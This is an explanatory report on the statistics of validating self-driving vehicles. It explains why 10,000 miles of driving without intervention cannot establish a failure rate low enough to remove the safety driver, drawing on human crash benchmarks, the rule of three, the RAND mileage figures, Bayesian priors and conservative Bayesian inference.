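# Why test drives without intervention do not show that a vehicle is safe without a safety driver

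## What is a test run without intervention taken to show?

Companies that develop self-driving vehicles test them on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and the vehicle and can take control at any moment. When a company wants to run the vehicle with that seat empty, its case often includes a long series of test drives on which the safety driver never had to intervene. Suppose a vehicle has completed 1,000 test drives of ten miles each, 10,000 miles in all, without an intervention, and its developer now proposes driverless operation. This means driving on public roads with nobody in the vehicle or following it who is ready to take over at once.

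The proposal makes sense only for a certain kind of vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by levels, and most of the vehicles at issue here are Level 4. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that handles the whole driving task within a specified set of conditions, without needing a human driver. These operating conditions include the roads, speeds, weather, hours and traffic in which the driving system (the hardware and software that drive the vehicle) is supposed to work. A Level 4 system must also cope with its own breakdowns, for example by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. Developers may put a person in the driver's seat during development and testing, but the finished product operates without one.

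Driver assistance differs from a Level 4 prototype because a car that keeps its lane and distance on the highway still needs a person to control or actively monitor it the whole time. For that reason, *Express Terms* (2026), draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, exclude such cars from the category of autonomous vehicles. The same rules include a Level 4 prototype whether or not someone sits in it to monitor it. With driver assistance, a month without a correction is therefore no reason for the driver to leave the seat. The goal with a Level 4 prototype is to remove that person, and the open question is when.

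A safety driver mostly watches. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules the state adopted in April 2026, lists what the driver monitors: the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the driving system reacts to traffic. The driver must also be able to take over immediately. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) compares the job to that of a driving instructor with a second brake pedal, but describes it as harder because it lasts so long and gets duller as the driving system improves. Some companies therefore put two people in the car, one to watch the road and one mostly to monitor the software.

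In this report, an intervention is any occasion when the safety driver takes control from the driving system. This includes both swerving around a cyclist at the last second and taking the wheel near roadworks as a precaution, when the system might have managed on its own. A failure is an error by the driving system that would cause the harm in question if no person prevented it, and many interventions prevent no failure.

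For years, California required companies to report "disengagements", its term for switching off the automated mode, and the reports included precautionary and routine takeovers as well as alarming ones. California DMV concluded that these reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and the 2026 rules instead require companies to report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. Harmless takeovers can't have distorted the result of the 1,000 drives, because there were no takeovers at all. But the criticism still applies in another respect, because how often safety drivers take over depends partly on their employer's instructions. A company that tells them to hold back will record longer runs without a takeover from the same vehicle.

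### From a clean run to an empty seat

The developer's argument has four steps, and each of them can go wrong in its own way.

1. In 1,000 drives the safety driver never intervened. This holds only if the developer logged every takeover and did not pick these drives afterwards out of a longer record that had interventions in it.
2. So the driving system did not fail. But some failures pass without an intervention, as when the safety driver misses an error and somebody in another car brakes in time.
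3. So the driving system will rarely fail. Here the trouble is that 1,000 drives may be too few to reveal a rare failure, and that later drives may differ from the tested ones.
4. So nobody need be ready to take over. Yet "rarely" may still be too often for the harm at stake, and a person who almost never acts may prevent the worst of it on the day it matters.

The second step is a claim about the past, which better records could in principle settle. In the third, the developer generalizes from a sample of drives to future drives. The last step is a decision about how much risk other road users should bear. Data from more miles can inform that decision but cannot settle it.

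The run is still useful evidence. Templeton relays two figures that were circulating in 2018 for how often a test vehicle needed real help. Uber's vehicles reportedly needed it once every 13 miles, while Google's project had at one time reported once every 80,000 miles. A vehicle with Uber's rate would have needed help about 770 times in 10,000 miles, so the clean run rules that vehicle out, assuming the safety driver was alert. The run does much less to rule out a vehicle with Google's rate, which would usually complete 10,000 miles without trouble. Without a safety driver, that vehicle would still get into trouble about once every 80,000 miles, with nobody there to help.

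Regulators do require a minimum test mileage. Under the rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and for another 50,000 miles without one before applying to deploy it commercially. Heavy vehicles need 500,000 miles in each phase. The vehicle in the example has covered a fifth of the first 50,000 miles. The state also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. So even five times the mileage in the example would not be enough in California without further evidence.

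### Two objections that sound alike

The claim that 1,000 drives without intervention do not make the vehicle safe can mean two different things, and arguments about self-driving cars often switch between the two meanings.

On the weak reading, the objection is that after 1,000 drives without intervention, the next one could still go wrong. This is true, but it is also true of every licensed human driver, and of the same vehicle after a billion miles without a problem. If the mere possibility of failure were a reason to keep a second person in the car, every taxi would need one. Templeton points out that the public already accepts teenagers on the road, first with an adult and then alone after what he calls a ridiculously simple test, although everyone knows that some of them will crash. A developer who faces only the weak objection can fairly dismiss it, because it refutes only the claim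 that the vehicle cannot fail, and a careful developer does not make that claim.

On the strong reading, the objector means that the run is compatible with an unacceptably high failure rate, where the rate is the expected number of failures per drive or per mile. A clean run limits this rate only loosely. For example, 1,000 drives without a failure cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of about one failure in 330 drives. This objection has a definite answer in any given case. It weakens as clean miles accumulate, and enough of the right evidence removes it. It also rightly requires the developer to show that the failure rate is low enough, not just that no failure came to light.

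A licensing examiner sees far less than 10,000 miles of driving before passing a teenager, but also relies on decades of records of how people who pass such tests go on to drive. A new driving system has no such records, and its errors need not resemble a beginner's.

Judging whether a rate of harm is "too high to accept" requires a numerical limit, which depends on the type of harm. A city would tolerate a much higher rate of scraped bumpers than of deaths. Most people who try to set the limit start from the rate at which human drivers now cause that harm.

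### How often human drivers crash

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, counted 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives the rate as 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles; the figure of 1.20, which is still in use, is based on a slightly higher early count. In its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), NHTSA projects 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, with the reported count due in early 2027. The agency estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The full-year rate will probably be a little higher, because in 2025, as in most recent years, the death rate was higher in the second half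 than in the first.

Deaths are the rarest harm on the list. For the commoner ones 2024 is the latest full year, and the count depends on who is counting. The National Safety Council (NSC), a nonprofit organization, prints NHTSA's totals next to its own, which add an estimate of the crashes that never reach the police. Dividing each total by the 3,294 billion miles that Americans drove in 2024 gives these rates:

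| Outcome in 2024 | Number | Per 100 million miles | Average miles per occurrence | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million | NHTSA |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 74 | 1.4 million | NHTSA |
| Police-reported crashes | 6.18 million | 188 | 533,000 | NHTSA |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 10.9 million | 332 | 301,000 | NHTSA, in NSC |
| All crashes, including unreported | 13.1 million | 398 | 251,000 | NSC |

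The country has one reported crash for every 533,000 miles driven. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a single car is in a reported crash more often, about once every 301,000 miles. The rate per vehicle is the relevant one for a proposal about a single vehicle.

Unreported crashes are a bigger problem for comparisons with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those that caused injuries. A company's test vehicles will look too dangerous if it counts every scratch against a human record that is missing half the crashes, and too safe if it compares only their serious crashes with human crashes of every severity.

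The national death rate also combines states and vehicle types with very different rates. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A driving system with a rate of 1.0 would be safer than the New Mexico average but about twice as deadly as the Rhode Island average. By vehicle type, NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* gives 1.05 occupant deaths per 100 million miles for passenger cars, 0.63 for light trucks and 28.00 for motorcycles.

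The human crash rate used as a benchmark for a driving system can change even within one city, because "all driving is not equal in terms of crash risk," as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. They all work for Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the country, and so have a stake in how these comparisons are made, but they give a good example from a study of one driving system's expansion in San Francisco. In early testing, the vehicles kept to areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, more of the mileage was in dense districts, and the human crash rate for the areas where the vehicles drove was more than 30% above the county average. The benchmark rose because the vehicles were driving in different places, so one from the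 testing period would have been too low for the commercial service.

Teoh and colleagues, who work outside the industry, deal with this by matching driving conditions. They compared crashes involving Waymo's driverless vehicles with human crashes from the same urban areas and years, leaving out interstates and freeways because the driverless vehicles did not use them at the time. They could not match the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers do not include it.

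The benchmark also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. In 2024, 30% of the deaths occurred in crashes involving a drunk driver or motorcycle rider, or 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who thinks a driving system should match a sober driver will want a benchmark nearer 0.8, while someone who asks only whether it would make the roads safer overall can use the average for all drivers. Both positions are defensible, but a developer should say which one it holds before it looks at the results. Either way, the human figures include crashes that the driver did nothing to cause, whereas a failure, as defined here, is the driving system's own error. A driving system whose failures alone matched the human crash rate would therefore crash more often than people do, because other drivers would also run into it.

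As a rough benchmark, an average unsupervised human driver would complete the 10,000 miles without a police-reported crash about 97 times in 100, based on the national rate for 2024. A driver with ten times that crash rate would still do so about 72 times in 100.

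## How low a failure rate can a failure-free run establish?

Suppose the safety driver in the example missed nothing, so that the 1,000 drives without an intervention were also drives without a failure. Even with this assumption, which favors the developer, the failure rate could be above zero, and we can calculate how high it could be after a run of this length.

The standard model assumes that drives are independent and that each has the same probability of failure, p. The probability of one drive without a failure is then 1 − p, and the probability of n such drives in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions, but they accept such models as a useful approximation.

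Here is what the formula gives for vehicles of different quality:

| True failure rate | Average miles between failures | Chance of 1,000 drives without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 drives | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 334 drives | 3,340 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 drives | 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 5,000 drives | 50,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 30,100 drives | 301,000 | 97% |

If the failures are police-reported crashes, the bottom row shows the crash rate of the average American car. A vehicle that crashes six times as often, once every 50,000 miles, would still have about an 82% chance of completing the 10,000 miles without a crash. It would have a 37% chance of completing even the 50,000 test miles that California requires before driverless testing without a crash.

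### The rule of three

The table gives the chance of a failure-free run for a given failure rate. A developer who has a failure-free run and wants to know the failure rate needs the reverse calculation. Conventionally, this means finding the 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate at which a run of the same length would be failure-free only 5% of the time.

To find the upper bound, we set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.9957. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 2.9957/n. Rounding up gives the "rule of three", which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same factor for fatal crashes per kilometer and show how it grows with the required confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, the factor is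 9.2 instead of 3.

For the example, the rule gives 3/1,000, or one failure in 333 drives. The exact solution is one failure in 334 drives, or one per 3,340 miles. Counting 10,000 miles instead of 1,000 drives doesn't change the result, because only the total distance matters when the failure rate is constant.

By the same rule, showing that a vehicle fails less than once in a given distance requires driving about three times that distance without a failure. Ruling out a crash rate of one per 50,000 miles takes 150,000 miles without a crash. Showing that a vehicle is in reported crashes no more often than the average car takes about 900,000 miles, or ninety runs like the one in the example.

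### What the 95% refers to

After 1,000 drives without a failure, the probability that the vehicle fails less than once in 334 drives need not be 95%. Suppose 200 developers each test a vehicle that fails on average once in 300 drives. About seven of them will get through 1,000 drives without a failure, by luck. Each of the seven will correctly calculate a 95% upper bound of one failure in 334 drives, but all seven vehicles fail more often than that.

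The 95% describes the method. If someone uses it repeatedly, on vehicles of any quality, the stated bound will be too low in at most about 5% of tests. The probability that this particular vehicle's failure rate is below its bound also depends on what there was reason to believe about the vehicle before the first drive.

One in 334 is also not an estimate of how often the vehicle fails. The vehicle may fail a thousand times less often than that and still have the same failure-free run.

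The 5% also assumes that the developer makes only one attempt. If a vehicle fails once in 334 drives on average, and the developer restarts the count after every failure without improving anything, the developer has a better than even chance of getting a clean run of 1,000 drives to put in the application within 14 attempts.

The result also depends on the chosen confidence level. Common choices are 95% and 99%, but the automotive industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests vehicle components. At 50%, the same 1,000 drives would "demonstrate" a failure rate of one in 1,443 drives, less than a quarter of the rate at 95%, with no change to the vehicle. But a vehicle failing at exactly that rate would pass the test half the time.

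### The RAND figures

The remark about components comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), the best-known study of this question, written by Kalra and Paddock and published by the research organization RAND. At that time Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in automated mode and had been in 11 crashes. Other researchers had compared this record with human driving, but the fleet had driven too little for them to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles would be enough.

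They ask how far vehicles must drive (1) without a failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than the human rate, (2) to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and (3) to show that it is 20% lower than the human rate. The human rates are from 2013: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All answers below are for 95% confidence.

| What the driving is meant to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
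|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three. In 2013 people drove about 92 million miles per death, and three times that is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The vehicle in the example would have to complete its run 27,500 times.

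Using a newer death rate changes the figure only modestly. The lower the death rate for human drivers, the more miles a driving system must go without a death to show that it is no worse. At 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the early figure for 2024, it needs 250 million miles. At the 1.10 that NHTSA estimates for 2025, it needs 272 million, close to Kalra and Paddock's figure. NHTSA's annual rates since 2014 range from 1.08 to 1.38, which correspond to 277 million and 217 million miles.

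The required mileage depends more on what is counted than on which year's data is used. Kalra and Paddock divide deaths by miles, but one crash can kill several people, and the relevant rate for a test fleet is the number of vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile. NSC gives NHTSA's count of 55,620 such vehicles in 2024, or 1.69 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 177 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to establish parity with the average vehicle. Excluding crashes that the vehicle's own driver did nothing to cause would raise the required mileage.

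The required distance also depends on the country's death rate. Germany had 4.0 deaths per billion kilometers in 2019, so a fleet there would need to drive about 750 million kilometers (465 million miles) without a death. Gottschalk and colleagues, who use the German figures, also assume that people will want machines to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. They admit that this factor has no deeper justification, but whatever factor one chooses multiplies the required distance.

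Every version of the calculation requires more miles than a developer could drive before launch. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had reached 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Those totals are of the required order of magnitude, but Waymo drove the miles after it had removed the safety driver, so they could not have informed that decision.

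### When the run is not clean

All of this assumes that nothing goes wrong during the test. One failure does not spoil the method, but it makes the test longer. Instead of the chance of no failures, one now sets the chance of *at most one* failure equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

After one failure, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.74, and after two it becomes 6.30. A single failure in the 1,000 drives would raise the upper bound from one in 334 to one in 211, and the vehicle would need almost 600 more drives without a failure to bring it back to one in 334. At Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for deaths, one death raises the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles, and a second raises it to 578 million.

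The developer should also decide beforehand how long the test will be. Suppose the plan is to stop at 275 million miles if there have been no deaths, but to continue to 435 million if there has been exactly one. A fleet with the human death rate then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Vehicles that are safer than human drivers can also fail a test that allows no deaths. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. So 275 million miles is a lower bound, as Kalra and Paddock present it. It would be enough only if the fleet had no deaths over that distance, whether through luck or because it was nearly perfect.

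If a fleet is safer than human drivers but far from perfect, showing that it is safer requires driving until enough deaths have occurred to compare the two death rates. If the fleet's rate is 20% lower, a test of about 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, so half of such tests would miss it. Raising that chance, called the test's power, to 80% takes just over 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the fleet of 100 vehicles. At the assumed rate, about 99 people would die during the test, compared with an expected 124 if humans drove the same distance.

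These totals depend heavily on how much better the driving system is than human drivers. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. For a system that halves the death rate, their formula gives about 1.1 billion, although it becomes crude there because the comparison would rest on about six deaths. They note that fewer miles might be enough if society only required proof that the vehicles are not much worse than human drivers. However, they treat the human death rate as exactly known, and allowing for its uncertainty would add miles.

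### Do minor crashes predict deaths?

A developer can answer that tests should measure crashes and injuries instead of deaths, because they are common enough to count. Kalra and Paddock agree that a few million miles could establish an acceptable rate for them. A large fleet can drive that far, but the example vehicle's 10,000 miles are less than 1% of the 1.6 million that Kalra and Paddock ask for.

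Jonathan Slotkin argued in the *New York Times* in 2025 that Waymo's reductions in injuries and airbag deployments over roughly 100 million driverless miles looked like the kind of early result that leads doctors to stop a clinical trial because the treatment works. Michael Barnard replied in CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* that about one death occurs per 100 million miles of driving, so a record of that length is too short to show whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. Barnard says he is no statistician, but the arithmetic supports him on this point. The two disagree less than it seems, because Slotkin's evidence is mostly about injuries and Barnard accepts that it is promising.

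A developer could try to estimate a driving system's fatal crash rate from its overall crash rate. According to NHTSA, there were 170 police-reported crashes for every fatal one in 2024. If the same ratio held for the driving system, the developer could measure its crash rate and divide by 170. This would require only a small fraction of the driving needed to measure the fatal crash rate directly.

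Without such a ratio, a record of driving without casualties puts only a weak limit on the death rate. Everyone killed in a crash is also a casualty, so the death rate cannot be higher than the rate of deaths and injuries together. Driving 3.9 million miles without hurting anyone therefore establishes only that a fleet kills fewer than 77 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 70 times the human death rate.

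The ratio varies even among human drivers. According to NHTSA, deaths fell by 8% between 2022 and 2024 while reported crashes rose by 4%. The crash totals are estimates from a sample, and the rise after 2023 was not statistically significant, so it may be safer to say only that crashes did not fall along with deaths. The difference between countries is larger. Germany recorded 127 injured people per death in 2019 and the United States recorded 62 in 2024, though differences in how the two countries count injuries may explain some of that gap.

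There is direct evidence that the human ratio does not carry over to driving systems. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was only 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human crashes, depending on which crashes are included. In most of the more serious rear-end crashes, another driver ran into the driverless car.

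In Jang's severity comparison, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. Excluding driverless cars that had nobody inside to be hurt raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap.

Jang's result is good news for the developers, since applying the human ratio would have predicted too many injuries. But it covers 167 driverless crashes and does not address deaths. Jang also used a language model to sort the crashes by type from the operators' own descriptions, although checks suggest that the model's errors make the single-vehicle finding look weaker than it is.

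A more basic reason for caution is that minor crashes and deaths can come from different errors. A system that brakes too sharply will have minor rear-end crashes but may never kill anyone. Another may drive well in slow traffic but have a rare defect, such as trouble recognizing a person lying on a dark road, that seldom affects its driving but is deadly when it does.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard such a defect could be to detect. Suppose a driving system has 166 reported crashes per 100 million miles, half the average car's rate, and 0.85 fatal crashes, also half the average. Now add a defect that causes two more fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The overall crash rate rises from 166 to 168, too little to notice, but the fatal crash rate rises from 0.85 to 2.85, about 70% above the average car's. After 10 million miles, the developer would expect about 17 crashes with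 or without the defect, and even with it, there would be about a three in four chance that none had been fatal.

Slotkin's argument is stronger than one based on minor crashes, because injuries and airbag deployments are closer to deaths. If a system does better at each level of severity, and does so in the kinds of crash that kill people, it is harder to believe that it does worse on deaths. But this inference depends on knowing how the system's crashes happen and on having looked for a defect that would make deaths an exception to the pattern.

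## How likely is a failure on the drives still to come?

The developer cannot calculate the chance of a failure on later drives from an upper bound on the failure rate alone. The calculation also requires a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns to the possible failure rates before counting the test drives. The developer can then use Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities with the test results.

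### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the simplest case in the eighteenth century, when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. His prior treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under the same assumptions as before, a vehicle with failure rate p has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n drives without a failure. Averaging over all values of p gives

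∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m drives without a failure is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that m more clean drives follow n clean ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure in the next m drives is the remainder:

m/(n + m + 1)

For the next drive alone, m is 1 and the chance is 1/(n + 2).

The result for a single drive can also be derived without calculus. We can represent each drive by a random number between 0 and 1, and the drive fails if its number is below p. Since p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, it is one more such random number. After 1,000 clean drives, p is the lowest of 1,001 numbers. The next drive fails only if its number is even lower, and the newest of 1,002 random numbers has a 1 in 1,002 chance of being the lowest.

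Some people object to assigning a probability to a probability. Zabell (1989) points out that a version of the rule for a finite series of trials avoids this, because it uses the fraction of successes in the series instead of p.

Here is what the rule gives after the 1,000 clean drives, with the time that a fleet of 100 identical vehicles would need if each made ten drives a day:

| Further drives | Time for the fleet | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
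|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 50% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | 91% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 100 days | 99% | 100 |

The fleet does as much driving in a day as the whole test included. Under Laplace's prior, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is one half. The expected number of failures that day is one, because if any occur, the failure rate is probably one of the higher ones, and there are two failures on average. If the first day passes without a failure, the chance of a failure on the second day falls to a third. After another day without a failure, it falls to a quarter.

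Fleet size matters even when the failure rate is known and low. The average American car is in a police-reported crash about once in 30,100 ten-mile drives. At that rate, one vehicle making ten drives a day would crash about once in eight years, but a fleet of 100 such vehicles would have a crash about every 30 days. That rate looks negligible to a person watching one vehicle, though the risk per drive is the same in the fleet.

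### Two people, one test, different answers

Laplace's prior is implausible for a car. It implies a 50% chance that the vehicle fails on more than half its drives, and only a 0.1% chance that it fails less than once in 1,000 drives. Nobody would put a vehicle with those odds on a public road, even with a safety driver. An engineer who has seen the vehicle perform well on a test track has good reason to expect fewer failures than Laplace's rule predicts.

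Other priors lead to other predictions. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. One can also imagine two people who think the vehicle is either good, with one failure in 100,000 drives, or bad, with one in 300. Before the test, the optimist gives the good vehicle a 90% chance, and the skeptic gives it 10%. All four then see the same 1,000 clean drives:

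| Prior | Chance that the next drive fails | At least one failure in 1,000 drives | At least one failure in 100,000 drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (uniform) | 1 in 1,002 | 50% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 2,002 | 29% | 90% |
| Optimist | 1 in 43,000 | 1.4% | 63% |
| Skeptic | 1 in 1,200 | 24% | 72% |

The test lowers the skeptic's probability that the vehicle is bad from 90% to 24%, and the optimist's from 10% to 0.4%. But the skeptic still puts the risk of a failure in the next 1,000 drives about 18 times as high as the optimist does, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. To settle their disagreement, they would have to do more test drives or examine why each of them believed what they did before the test.

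### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit was this strict because the risk adds up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

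They argue that someone who knows nothing else about a program, and sees it run for some number of hours without failing, should expect an even chance that it runs for as long again. This is Laplace's result applied to hours instead of drives. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

A stronger prior shortens the test, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the prior must then supply nearly all of the final confidence. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their solutions, the assessor must already have given it a 45.8% chance before the test, and in another, 49.9%, so the test adds at most 4.2 percentage points. Similarly, a developer who claims even odds of a million drives without a failure, after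 1,000 drives without one, must have been nearly that confident before the first drive.

Finding and fixing errors during a test helps less as the test goes on, because frequent errors show up first and rare ones remain. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. No test would find a particular fault that rare, but a system with thousands of such faults would fail often.

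In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

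A redundant system of three separately written programs that vote can outperform any one of them, but its failure rate is hard to establish by testing. Testers can measure how often each program errs, but the system fails when two err together, and multiplying their individual error rates gives the rate of joint errors only if the errors are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each err once in 100,000 hours. With independent errors, two would err together only about once in 10 billion hours. If joint errors actually occurred once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would most likely show none, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the errors were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program received a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

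How far this applies to cars depends on the type of harm. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles is about three deaths per 10 million hours, some 300 times the rate that the aircraft requirement allows. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure per 10 million hours. A driving system that matches human drivers on deaths would narrowly miss that threshold, while one that is 100 times safer would easily meet it. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles driving day and night could cover the 275 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's calculation in about six and a half weeks. The expense of running that many vehicles with safety drivers around the clock is a bigger obstacle than the time, especially as the system may turn out not to be good enough. Testing can show much more about reported crashes, which are hundreds of times more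 common than deaths.

Later authors often wrote that Littlewood and Strigini had set a fixed numerical limit on how dependable a system can be shown to be. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, they deny having set one. They think their basic message still holds, but the limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and what engineers know about similar systems.

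### Using only the beliefs one can defend

If testing cannot supply enough confidence, the rest has to come from the prior. Few developers could defend a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. The shape of a curve chosen for convenience would add assumptions for which they have no evidence, and these can strongly affect the result after a test without failures. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the prior beliefs one can defend and computes the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving vehicles.

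Their main example concerns deaths, and the bar is the human rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It goes as follows:

1. The developer states one belief, for example, "I am 90% confident that the system is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." This means a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
2. The developer says nothing about how the 90% is spread over the rates below that goal, or the remaining 10% over the rates above it. Infinitely many priors fit this description.
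3. Among all of these, the method finds the prior that leaves the least confidence, after the test miles, that the system is no deadlier than human drivers.
4. The developer may claim only that much confidence.

After a test without deaths, the worst prior has all its probability at two death rates. The whole 90% lies exactly at the goal, because the clean miles would count more strongly in the system's favor if some of it lay at lower rates. The remaining 10% lies just above the human rate, because a system barely worse than human drivers is the hardest to rule out. A much deadlier system would probably have killed someone during the test, so the clean miles would soon make it improbable.

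Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal, p for the human rate and n for the miles driven without a death. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the system is no deadlier than human drivers:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is easier to solve with odds. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Driving n clean miles multiplies them by about e raised to the power (p − ε)n. The required distance is therefore ln 2.11 divided by (p − ε), or 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

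Zhao and colleagues give those two figures. The same formula yields the others in this table:

| Prior confidence that the system is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than people |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

A developer who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated without any prior, while one who starts with 95% needs no test at all, because the prior already assumes what the test is meant to show. The method protects against unsupported assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it does not check whether the initial 90% or 95% is justified.

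The 10,000 miles in the example add almost nothing to a claim about deaths, raising a prior confidence of 90% to only 90.001%. They add slightly more to a claim about reported crashes, which are more common. If the developer is 90% confident that the vehicle crashes 100 times less often than the average car, the run raises the confidence that it is no worse than average to 90.3%. Reaching 95% would take about 227,000 miles without a crash, compared with 900,000 under the rule of three.

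With 90% prior confidence, one death during the test raises the distance this method requires from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the most pessimistic prior assigns the 90% probability to the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one per million billion miles. A death during the test would be very unlikely at that rate, so the one that happened is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. The 1.6 billion miles therefore depend partly on a rough guess about how safe a vehicle can be, which makes almost no difference if nobody dies.

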